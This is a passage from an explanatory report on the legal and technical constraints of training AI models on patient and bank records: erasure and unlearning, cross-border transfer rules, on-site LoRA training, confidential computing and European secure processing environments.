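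Whether a model's weights contain PHI matters most when the model leaves the hospital. If they do, giving them to an unrelated hospital is a disclosure that needs a legal basis, and a vendor must return or destroy them, if feasible, when its contract ends. A cautious hospital would treat weights trained on identifiable notes as PHI until testing gives it good reason not to.

### When the training was unlawful

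If a European developer trained a model without a legal basis, the consequences depend partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's opinion covers three situations.

| Who uses the model | Personal data in the model? | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Regulators decide case by case whether the use is also unlawful |
| Another organisation | Yes | It should have checked how the developer trained the model |
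| Either | No, the developer made it anonymous first | The unlawful training does not affect later use |

When the developer itself uses the model, an order to delete the unlawfully used data would also stop it from using that data in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for this later use, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, partly because people would not expect the later use.

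Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. A hospital that buys such a system can't rely on the declaration alone, because the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive. Hamburg's data protection authority would be more lenient, since it considers the developer solely responsible for violations during training.

The third situation gives developers a strong reason to make their models anonymous, but it also lets a company keep the benefit of unlawful training. Regulators can still fine the company for that training, order it to erase some or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, order it to erase the model. They may accept retraining as a less drastic remedy. National law can be stricter, and the EDPB cites an Italian rule against using data processed in breach of data protection law.

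### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models without having to show that the models had memorised anyone's data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and the models developed from them.

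These orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had, so the company cannot defend itself by showing that its model is anonymous. However, all three cases ended in settlements, which are weaker precedents than contested court rulings.

The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices does not cover banks and usually does not cover non-profit hospitals, but it does cover most of the companies that sell AI to them. A hospital that depends on a vendor's model could therefore lose the model because of how the vendor treated other people's data.

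### What an erasure request can require

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased on grounds such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful processing, but HIPAA gives patients no such right. Exceptions under the GDPR include research that erasure would seriously impair. If the request is valid, the controller deletes the person's rows from its datasets. If the model is anonymous, the weights need no change. Otherwise the controller has four main options.

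Retraining a model from scratch without the person's records is the only option that certainly removes their influence. This is cheap for a small fraud model or an adapter, but even a fairly small language model such as Lang1 would cost too much to retrain for every request. A hospital that trains only an adapter on its notes can retrain just the adapter.

**Partitioned training.** The controller can also plan for deletion before it trains. Suppose the illustrative EU bank divides its 5 million customers into 20 equal groups, trains a separate model on each and averages their scores. To remove one customer's records, the bank retrains one model on the other 249,999 customers in her group, instead of retraining on nearly 5 million. It can save more time by storing checkpoints during training and restarting from the last one saved before training reached her records.

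The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 30 customers spread at random across the groups ask for erasure in the same month, the bank can expect to retrain about 16 of the 20 models:

20 × (1 − (19/20)^30) ≈ 15.7

Each model also learns from fewer customers, which may reduce accuracy on rare kinds of fraud. The approach suits scoring models better than large language models because scores are easy to average.

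**Approximate unlearning** changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Szep and colleagues tested one such method, UnDial, which lowers the scores the model gives to the words it should forget and then trains the model to match its own adjusted predictions. They compared it with three other defences, including preference training, which teaches a model to favour text with identifiers masked, and differential privacy during fine-tuning.

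No method was best on every test. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced matches with any name in the dataset by more than 60%, the largest reduction. When the team drew 32 answers for each prompt, unlearning and preference training did considerably better. How well unlearning worked also depended heavily on which names the team chose for it.

This experiment doesn't show whether unlearning can satisfy an erasure request, because it applied unlearning to one set of names and measured leakage of different names. It tested whether unlearning reduces leakage in general, but a controller needs to know whether the model still retains one particular person's data. Membership inference is often too weak to confirm this, because an attack that finds 1.46% of training examples would usually miss that person's data if it were still there.

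Ordinary further training does not reliably remove memorised text. When Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after fine-tuning on new tasks, they found that it retained between 62% and 87% of the passages it had memorised from clinical guidelines, depending on the length of the prompt.

An output filter checks each answer and blocks personal data before the user sees it. Filters are quick to install and can prevent accidental disclosure, but they leave the weights unchanged, so they offer no protection if someone copies the weights and runs them without the filter. A filter that looks for a particular person's name also requires the controller to keep that name, which is hard to reconcile with a request to erase it.

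The EDPB mentions unlearning and output filters as safeguards that can support a controller's case for legitimate interests, but it does not say that either fulfils a valid erasure request. If the bank retrains its fraud model every month, it can leave the customer out of the next version. A hospital that retrains a language model once a year would find it much harder to argue that waiting for the next version meets the GDPR's requirement to erase data without undue delay.

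## Which countries may the data, the computation and the model be in?

A hospital or bank that may lawfully train a model on its records still has to decide where to train it. The GDPR lets personal data leave Europe only under certain conditions. HIPAA has no such restriction, but since 2025 a separate US rule has limited access from China and five other countries to bulk health and financial records, even if the records are de-identified. Some countries also require organisations to keep certain records within their borders.

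### Storage, access and legal power

People use "data sovereignty" for three things: which country the servers are in, which countries people can reach the data from, and which countries' courts or agencies can order someone to hand the data over. Suppose a German hospital keeps patient records on servers in Frankfurt that it rents from an American company whose support staff work in India. The records are in Germany, staff in India may be able to read them, and an American court may be able to order the company to hand them over.

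French rules require hosting companies to report some of these facts separately. The disclosure table of OCI Informatique & Digital, a French host, has one column for access to health data from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and another for whether the host or a subcontractor is exposed to a risk of such access.

An organisation has to consider all three for every copy that training creates, including checkpoints, logs and backups.

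### Patient records outside the United States

HIPAA does not require hospitals to keep PHI in the United States. A hospital may fine-tune a model on servers in Ireland if it has a business associate agreement with the cloud company and considers the location in its security risk assessment.

State laws and contracts may be stricter. Since January 2026, Texas has required organisations covered by its medical records law to keep electronic health records physically in the US. Florida has a similar law that also allows storage in Canada. Some state Medicaid programmes forbid contractors to send data abroad, and hospitals' contracts with insurers may do the same. It is unclear whether a copy made for training counts as an electronic health record under the Texas law, but a cautious hospital would keep it in the US.

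### How personal data may leave Europe

Sending personal data to an organisation outside the European Economic Area is a transfer under the GDPR. The sender must have a legal basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exception, and must also satisfy the transfer rules.

A transfer is simplest if the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination, which is a finding that the country, or a sector within it, offers "essentially equivalent" protection (Bird & Bird, *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). Japan and Switzerland have such decisions, so a hospital can send data there without a special contract for the transfer.

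For other countries, most organisations use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms written by the Commission. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the people it is about can enforce some of the terms themselves. Corporate groups can instead ask regulators to approve binding rules for all their companies.

A contract binds the company that signs it but not that company's government. Since a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the sender has therefore had to assess whether the destination country's law and practice would undermine the clauses. In this transfer assessment, the sender considers what the data are, who receives them and how far local authorities can access them. If the protection falls short and extra measures can't fix it, the sender must not transfer the data.

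Encryption can be enough to protect a backup stored abroad if the only key stays in Europe. It helps less with training, because ordinary training software needs readable records. The EDPB concluded in 2021 that it could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud company needs readable data and its government's powers to access that data go too far. Techniques for computing on encrypted data may eventually change that.

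The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when a person who knows the risks of the transfer explicitly consents to it. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly, so they are a poor basis for regularly sending records abroad for training.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The adequacy decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023. It covers only American organisations that join and publicly commit to its rules. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

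Only organizations subject to the FTC or the Department of Transportation can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so banks and most non-profit hospitals cannot. An EU hospital can use the framework to send records to an AI company that has joined, but would usually need standard contractual clauses to send them to a non-profit hospital in Boston.

The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). On 3 September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a request by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, to annul the third, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework.

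Much of the case concerned the Data Protection Review Court, an American body that reviews Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The General Court found no reason to doubt the review court's independence. It also held that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation if there is judicial review afterwards. FKKS's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the Data Protection Review Court provides this review.

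Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not guarantee its independence.
- The review court is not a tribunal previously established by law.
- Bulk collection should need prior authorisation.
- The US president can secretly update the objectives that justify bulk collection.

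The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause, is a separate threat to the framework because the adequacy decision refers to the FTC's independence. In July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework. The privacy group noyb responded to the ruling with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. Its honorary chair, Max Schrems, who brought the cases against both earlier arrangements, has been preparing another.

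US and EU officials told a conference in November that the ruling did not endanger the framework. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce pointed out that a complaint passes through the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and did not affect other transfer tools.

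Klingvall's argument works for *Slaughter* but not for Latombe's appeal. If the Court of Justice found the American safeguards on surveillance inadequate, organisations using standard clauses would have the same problem, because their transfer assessments rely on those safeguards too. A hospital should still prepare standard clauses as a fallback, but to protect its project against both outcomes, it would have to keep the records in Europe and prevent access from elsewhere.

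### Logging in from abroad

Personal data can be transferred without anyone moving a file. The EDPB counts it as a transfer when an organisation makes the data available to a separate controller or processor outside the European Economic Area. If a vendor's engineer in Boston opens a note stored on a server in Munich, the engineer could read and copy it in the United States, and American law applies to the vendor.

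The EDPB does not consider it a transfer when the hospital's own employee reads the note while travelling, because the employee is not a separate organisation. The hospital must still protect the data, and may decide to block logins from some countries.

The Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly over letting staff in China remotely read European users' data stored elsewhere. The authority found that TikTok had not shown that the data received protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok challenged the decision.

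### American orders for data in Europe

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, cloud and communications companies subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. American investigators could order a US cloud company to hand over a hospital's records stored in Frankfurt. They normally need a warrant for the contents, so the Act does not allow them to search whole archives at will.

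A company that complies with an American court order to disclose personal data may break European law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign disclosure order is recognised only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although the company may have another ground for the transfer. The company can ask the American court to cancel the order, but if the court refuses, it may have to break one law or the other.

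According to the EDPB, renting servers from the European subsidiary of an American company is not in itself a transfer, but sending records to American authorities would be. The hospital has to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so it should consider the risk of such a disclosure before signing.

If the hospital holds the only encryption keys, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. That protection normally disappears while a model trains on the company's machines. Using a European-owned provider reduces the risk, but the provider may still come under the Act if it does enough business in the United States.

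### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025, and its audit requirements followed in October. The department's *Data Security* page likens the rule to export controls and lists AI development among the ways foreign adversaries could use the data. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) distinguishes the rule's national security purpose from HIPAA's protection against unauthorised disclosure, but a hospital has to comply with both sets of rules.

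The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons", who include:

- companies based in those countries
- foreign companies at least half owned by such companies or by the countries themselves
- foreigners who mainly live there or work for a covered company

Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese engineer living in Germany and working for a German company is normally outside the rule.

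The rule applies to health data or financial data (including card purchases) on more than 10,000 Americans, and to human genomic data on more than 100. DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* requires an organisation to add up its transactions with the same foreign party over 12 months. If a dataset mixes types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies.

These limits apply even if the data are "anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". HIPAA lets a hospital freely sell notes it has de-identified under Safe Harbor, but this rule prohibits selling the notes of more than 10,000 patients to a Chinese AI company.

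The organisation may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, or give one access to bulk genomic data in any covered transaction. It may hire a covered person, buy services from one or accept investment from one only if the organisation meets certain conditions. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) lists them: federal security requirements, a written compliance programme, a yearly independent audit and records kept for ten years.

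In one example in Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and licenses it to customers worldwide, including its parent. The chatbot can reproduce health data it was trained on. The licence is prohibited because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could extract the data. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* gives another example, which applies the ban on evasion to a company that licenses an algorithm in order to pass its training data to a Chinese or other covered parent.

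These examples show that the Justice Department considers what a model can reveal, although they do not change the rule's text. A hospital group that wanted to license its summary model in Hong Kong would need evidence that customers could not extract patients' notes from it. A model like the one that copied family doctors' notes would be a clear risk.

The rule exempts data sharing by banks that is an ordinary part of financial services. For example, an American bank may share customer data with Chinese banks to identify fraud. But the exemption for corporate groups does not cover sending bulk financial data to a Chinese subsidiary to develop a software tool. Hiring a data scientist who lives in China and giving them access to bulk customer data to build an AI assistant is also a restricted transaction.

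The rule does not require anyone to store data in the United States, and a German cloud company is not normally a covered person. However, an American hospital that sells bulk data to a German company must contractually bar the company from reselling the data to a country of concern or a covered person, and must report any violation within 14 days of learning of it.

The rule's main terms have not changed in 2026. On 15 July, the eCFR text of *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still listed the original definitions, and in August Anderson and colleagues named the same six countries. The maximum civil penalty is the higher of $377,700, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

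Private plaintiffs can't sue under the rule, so some have sued instead under a federal law on intercepting communications, arguing that violating the rule makes the interception unlawful. In June 2026 a court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, against the advertising company Index Exchange.

### France, India and China

**France** requires certification for companies that host health data for hospitals, other care providers or patients. A decree of 24 March 2026 requires these companies to store the data only in the European Economic Area (AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026)). The decree's sovereignty duties were due to apply from September, according to Privacy World's *V2.0 Certification of French Health Data Hosting Service Providers* (2026).

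The hosting contract must also address transfers and unauthorised access, according to March slides on the French digital health agency's site (esante.gouv.fr, 2026). Hosting without a certificate can bring a €45,000 fine and three years in prison, according to the agency's May slides (esante.gouv.fr, 2026). The current version of the certification requires hosts to tell customers about risks from non-European laws, but an American company can still qualify. Google Cloud did so in September 2025 (thiebaut, 2025, *Google Cloud Achieves HDS v2.0 Certification*).

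A stricter French standard, SecNumCloud, requires that nobody can use non-European law to access the data. The standard became more important in the dispute over the Health Data Hub, a public body that gives researchers access to health data. Marchandon reports that the government chose Microsoft to host the hub in 2019 without a competitive tender. The French data protection authority then refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full national dataset, citing the reach of American law.

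On 23 April 2026 the hub announced that it would move to Scaleway, a French cloud company. Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the hub is called in French, says it compared providers against more than 350 technical requirements. It expects to manage its own copy of the main national health database between late 2026 and early 2027. Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* reports that Scaleway held the health-hosting certificate in April but was still seeking SecNumCloud qualification. Choosing a French company had therefore not yet given the hub the protection that SecNumCloud, the stricter standard, certifies.

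**India's** rule is narrower but firmer. Since 2018 its central bank has required payment companies to store the full details of Indian payments only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. For cross-border payments, they may also keep a copy abroad. In 2021 the central bank barred Mastercard and American Express from taking new customers in India because they had not complied. It lifted the bans in 2022.

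A card network can't build a long-term training archive of domestic Indian payments in the United States. It would have to train in India, or train one model across several countries without moving the records. The rule covers payment data and does not mention model weights, so it is less clear whether the network could export the trained model.

**China** regulates exports of personal data according to how many people the data cover. A company must pass a government security assessment before it exports sensitive data, such as medical records or financial accounts, on 10,000 or more people in a calendar year. Below that number, the company usually has to file a standard contract or obtain certification, though China exempts some transfers, such as those necessary for a cross-border payment a customer requested. For data that aren't sensitive, the assessment starts at 1 million people.

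In China, operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal data, unless an exemption applies. Companies must also get government approval before they give foreign courts or police data stored in the country. A hospital in Shanghai would need the government's approval to send 20,000 patients' notes to a vendor in Germany. The American bulk data rule would not require a hospital in the United States to get approval to send that vendor the same number.

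### Records in Germany, engineers in America, weights in Singapore

Suppose a hospital in Munich keeps its patient records on servers in Germany and hires an American vendor to fine-tune a model on those servers. The vendor's engineers log in from California. The hospital then sends a copy of the weights to a cloud company in Singapore, which will run the model.

| Step | Is it a transfer under the GDPR? |
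|---|---|
| Storing the records in Germany | No |
| Letting the vendor's engineers read records from California | Yes |
| Copying the weights to Singapore | Only if they contain personal data |
| Sending new patients' notes to the model in Singapore | Yes |

Even if patients' names were replaced with codes before the engineers logged in, the notes would still be personal data when handled by a vendor working for the hospital, so the engineers' access would still be a transfer to the United States. The hospital can rely on the Data Privacy Framework if the vendor has joined it. Otherwise, it needs standard contractual clauses and a transfer assessment.

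The hospital could avoid this transfer by letting the engineers submit code and see only accuracy scores, while its own staff handle the records. It would also have to check what else the engineers can open, because an error log containing a patient's note would make personal data available in California.

The GDPR's transfer rules apply to the Singapore copy of the weights only if the weights fail the EDPB's test for anonymous models. In that case, the hospital would need standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Singaporean law, because Singapore has no adequacy decision.

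Even if the model's weights are anonymous, using the model in Singapore would send personal data there, because each note a doctor submits is about a current patient. German law is also stricter than the GDPR on where such data may go. Since 2024 it has allowed providers in the public health insurance system to process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the European Economic Area, in Switzerland or in a country with an adequacy decision. Standard contractual clauses would not meet that condition, so the hospital should run the model in Germany.

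## How can a model be trained without the data leaving a controlled environment?

An organisation can bring the model to its records instead of sending the records to the model's developer. It can train the model on its own machines, in a private cloud account, through a vendor's fine-tuning service, or in a secure processing environment, where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take out. These arrangements limit who can copy the records, but they do not make an unlawful purpose lawful or determine whether the trained model may leave the controlled environment.

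| Arrangement | Who can see the records | Who holds the weights | What the organisation has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machines | Its own staff | The organisation | Its own security |
| Private cloud account | Its own staff and potentially the cloud company | The organisation | The cloud company, and governments with power over it |
| Vendor's fine-tuning service | The vendor, within the limits of the contract | Usually the vendor | The vendor's promises on use and deletion |
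| Secure processing environment | Approved researchers and the operator | The operator, unless it approves an export | The researchers and the operator's checks |

### Training on the organisation's own machines

The example hospital group could download an open-weight model, copy it to servers in its own data centre and disconnect those servers from the internet. No vendor would receive the notes, so the group would not need a business associate agreement for the training. It would have to buy the hardware and employ people who can run it.

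Memory is usually the main obstacle. In a common method of full fine-tuning, each weight takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that help the software decide how far to move it. For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1.12 terabytes

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The group would need at least 14 H100s, and more to hold the computation's intermediate results.

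Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of weights. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension is the rank, which the engineers choose. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 16, the numbers are:

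- W has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights, all frozen.
- B has 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 weights.
- A has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 weights.

Training therefore adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, about 0.4% as many. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the software can add them, but BA can change the model's behaviour in only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs few such directions because the model already has most of the abilities involved. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

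Frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so 70 billion of them take 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Rank-16 additions to every large matrix in Meta's Llama 3 70B would create about 207 million new weights, which need another 3.3 gigabytes during training. Two H100s could barely hold both sets of weights, and long notes would require more memory. A variant called QLoRA compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, or about 35 gigabytes, which fits on one H100.

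LoRA can be less accurate than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) found that it did worse on programming and mathematics, although the models kept more of their other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but did worse when there was more to learn than the adapter could hold. Drafting discharge summaries should suit LoRA, because a good general model can already write and mainly has to learn the group's conventions. Pre-training on millions of notes, as NYU Langone did with Lang1, changes a model much more.

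LoRA stores everything the model learns from the notes in one adapter file, which would take up about 400 megabytes in the Llama example. The group can restrict access to this file, delete it or replace it without changing the public model. The adapter may contain memorised patient details, so it needs the same protection as any other weights trained on identifiable notes.

### How good are the models a hospital can download?

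Training on site rules out closed models, but this matters less than it used to. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on disconnected servers sends no data to China, though its purchasing rules may still exclude the model.

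For most hospitals, the gap is wider than three months because the leading open-weight models are too big for their hardware. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, has about 1 trillion weights, which would take 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each even if none of them were being trained. A hospital with two or four graphics processors has to choose a much smaller model. This may not matter much for prediction, since a Lang1 model with 1 billion weights beat far larger general models after training on past cases. Model size is more likely to matter for writing and reasoning.

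### Rented machines and confidential computing

In a private cloud account, the organisation rents machines, controls the logins and keeps the weights. Encryption protects the records in storage and when they move across a network, but normally not during training, when the processor needs readable data in memory. An administrator at the cloud company, or a hacker who had taken over its management software, could then in principle read the records.

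Confidential computing uses features of the hardware to protect data during the computation itself. If the hospital group rented a protected machine, training would work like this:

1. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud company's own software can see only the encrypted contents.
2. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This signed proof of what code is running is called an attestation. The graphics processor produces one of its own.
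3. A key server under the group's control checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It also compares the hashes with those of the software that the group approved. If they match, it releases the key to the notes.
4. The protected machine decrypts the notes and sends them through an encrypted channel to the graphics processor, which trains the model and blocks outside access to its memory.
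5. The machine encrypts the finished weights with the group's key before storing them.

The group then relies more on the chip manufacturers and less on the cloud company's staff. It also has to trust its own approved software, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. For example, the hardware will not stop an approved program from copying notes into an unencrypted error log.

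The protection slows the work more when more data moves between chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models answering questions on protected processors. For most typical questions the slowdown was below 7%, because computation inside the chip runs at normal speed and only the data entering or leaving it needs encryption.

Protection can slow training far more when several processors share the work, because they have to exchange gradients after every batch. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with four protected processors in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On average, each training step took eight times as long as it did without protection, which would turn a 12-hour run into four days. In the worst case, a step took 41.6 times as long. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors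 encrypt the links between chips in hardware, and the company advertises nearly the same speed with protection as without. A hospital can avoid this exchange by using a compressed model and an adapter that fit on a single processor.

Someone with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) describe a device they built for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and memory and records the encrypted traffic. On the Intel and AMD servers they attacked, the same data at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. With the attestation keys, an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, even for work on NVIDIA's graphics processors.

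Intel and AMD do not intend their products to prevent such physical attacks. That is a serious limitation for a hospital, because the cloud company owns the building and the servers. Confidential computing is good protection against a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but much weaker against a cloud company that is determined, or compelled, to get at the data.

### Using a vendor's fine-tuning service

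To fine-tune a closed model, a customer normally uploads examples to the model's developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. To train a model to write discharge summaries, each example might pair the notes from one hospital stay with the summary a doctor wrote. That company then trains the model on the examples and gives the customer private access to the adapted model, but the customer usually can't download it.

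The customer gets a strong model without buying hardware, but now controls the records mostly through its contract with the vendor. The contract should state how long the vendor keeps the uploaded examples, whether its staff may read them to check for misuse, which subcontractors handle them, and whether the vendor may use them to improve other models. Deleting the uploaded file is not enough if the adapted model remains on the vendor's servers, because the model may have memorised part of the file.

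A customer without the weights can test for memorisation only by sending queries, so it may miss leaks that an attacker with the weights could find. If the vendor retires the underlying model, the adapted version usually stops working and the customer has to train again. For a hospital that could run a good open-weight model itself, a few months' lead in the vendor's model is a weak reason to send it patient notes. A small clinic with no technical staff may be safer using a well-run service than a badly maintained server of its own.

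### How a secure processing environment works

Secure processing environments let outside researchers use records without receiving a copy. In Britain they are usually called trusted research environments or secure data environments. A researcher typically logs in to a remote desktop that contains the approved data and has no open internet connection. If she wants to use an outside program or an open-weight model, she asks the operator to import it. Before she can export a result, staff check whether it could reveal anything about a patient. They might refuse a table in which one cell describes only two people.

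Operators built most of these environments for statistics, and AI has new requirements. At a conference held by the research institute HDR UK (2025), Simon Thompson listed problems including a possible lack of computing power for large models and the need for staff with the expertise to review imported training code and judge the privacy risks of the trained models. Some environments have started to adapt. Dementias Platform UK has put more than 20 collections of brain scans into a standard format and offers high-performance computing alongside them.

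Protecting data in a controlled environment depends on closing every way out. The campaign group medConfidential, a fierce critic of British health data bodies, alleges in *The Adolescent Health Study* that UK Biobank's research platform had a function for downloading all the data. Checking each table that researchers submit for publication achieves little if they can take the whole dataset by another route.

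### The European Health Data Space

Regulation 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space, makes secure processing environments part of European Union law on health data. The Space covers both patient care and secondary use, meaning the use of health data for other purposes such as research. Each member state must designate at least one health data access body, a public body that decides who may use the data, and must name it to the European Commission by 26 March 2027.

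A company or university that wants to train a model will apply to an access body for a data permit. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments* explains that the applicant has to show a justified purpose and adequate guarantees. By default, a permit gives access to anonymised data, or to pseudonymised data if necessary. Someone who needs only a statistic can instead ask the access body to compute it.

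The access body then requests the records from the hospitals or other organisations that hold them. These organisations have three months to provide the records, and the access body can extend this by up to three more months in justified cases. The access body combines the records, pseudonymises or anonymises them, and makes them available in a secure processing environment. It may charge fees in proportion to its costs. It must publish each permit or refusal within 30 working days.

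The Regulation expressly allows the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems and medical devices, as a form of scientific research. The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high-quality and safe care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Companies can qualify, because the Regulation also lists product development as a form of scientific research.

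This could remove one of the GDPR's main obstacles for companies, the lack of a suitable Article 9 exception. According to its recitals, the new Regulation provides that exception for permitted secondary use, but a company still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

Even with a permit, nobody may use the data for advertising, to make job offers less favourable, or to deny people insurance or credit or give them worse terms. An insurer therefore can't obtain hospital records this way to train a model that sets premiums, and a bank can't use them for a lending model. Users must not try to re-identify patients, and they must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, unless the access body extends the period.

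Patients may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse the opt-out. An opt-out applies only to permits issued after it, so a patient's record can stay in the training set if the researcher already has a permit. Member states may also let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out, for certain important public purposes and under safeguards.

The Regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of it does not apply yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists application dates in 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Most rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but those for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts apply from 26 March 2031. The 2035 date concerns participation by countries outside the EU. Until 2029, researchers must use national systems, such as Finland's permit authority Findata.

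National authorities are still working out the details through a joint project, TEHDAS2. Its *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) covers the process from a user's first login to the export of results. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius et al., 2026) sets out technical and security requirements for the environments. The specification is not binding. When TEHDAS2 published separate guidance on permitted uses, Jenina Soimala, who co-wrote that guidance, expected real cases to raise new questions.

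### May the weights leave?

Under the Regulation, users may download only non-personal data from a secure processing environment, and the access body must review what they ask to download. Published results may contain only anonymous data. The Regulation's articles have no separate rule for model weights.

The EU's legislators evidently expected some models trained on patients' records to leave the controlled environment, although a strict reading of the rules might suggest that the weights never can. They allowed the data to be used to train algorithms for medical devices, and a diagnostic device would be of little use to a hospital if it worked only inside a research environment. They also required access bodies to report how many AI applications people develop with the data.

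A model may therefore leave the controlled environment only if its weights are not personal data. The natural standard for deciding this is the EDPB's test for anonymous models. Weights that fail the test have to stay inside, even if the researchers want them only for a harmless purpose.

This is difficult to check because staff can see how many patients each cell of a table describes, but can't read 70 billion model weights. Instead, someone has to attack the model and judge the results.

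The difficulty of exporting a trained model safely varies greatly with the type of model. A readmission score that adds up 40 coefficients, fitted to 100,000 patients, is unlikely to reveal any patient's data. A nearest-neighbour model classifies new patients by comparing them with stored records of earlier patients, so exporting the model would export the records. Language models trained on clinical notes are poor candidates for export, but models trained only on coded histories, such as EHRMamba2, are better ones.

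If researchers fine-tune an open-weight model with LoRA, only the adapter, a small set of added weights, has to leave the controlled environment, because anyone can download the base model. The adapter has far fewer weights than the full model in which to store individual records, which supports the case that it is anonymous but does not prove it.

Thompson suggested controls for models that might disclose personal data, such as limiting how many queries a user can send or monitoring the outputs. These controls work only while the operator keeps the weights and runs the model for others. But if the model runs inside the controlled environment, doctors would have to send each new patient's data there, and the operator would have to provide a service reliable enough for patient care.

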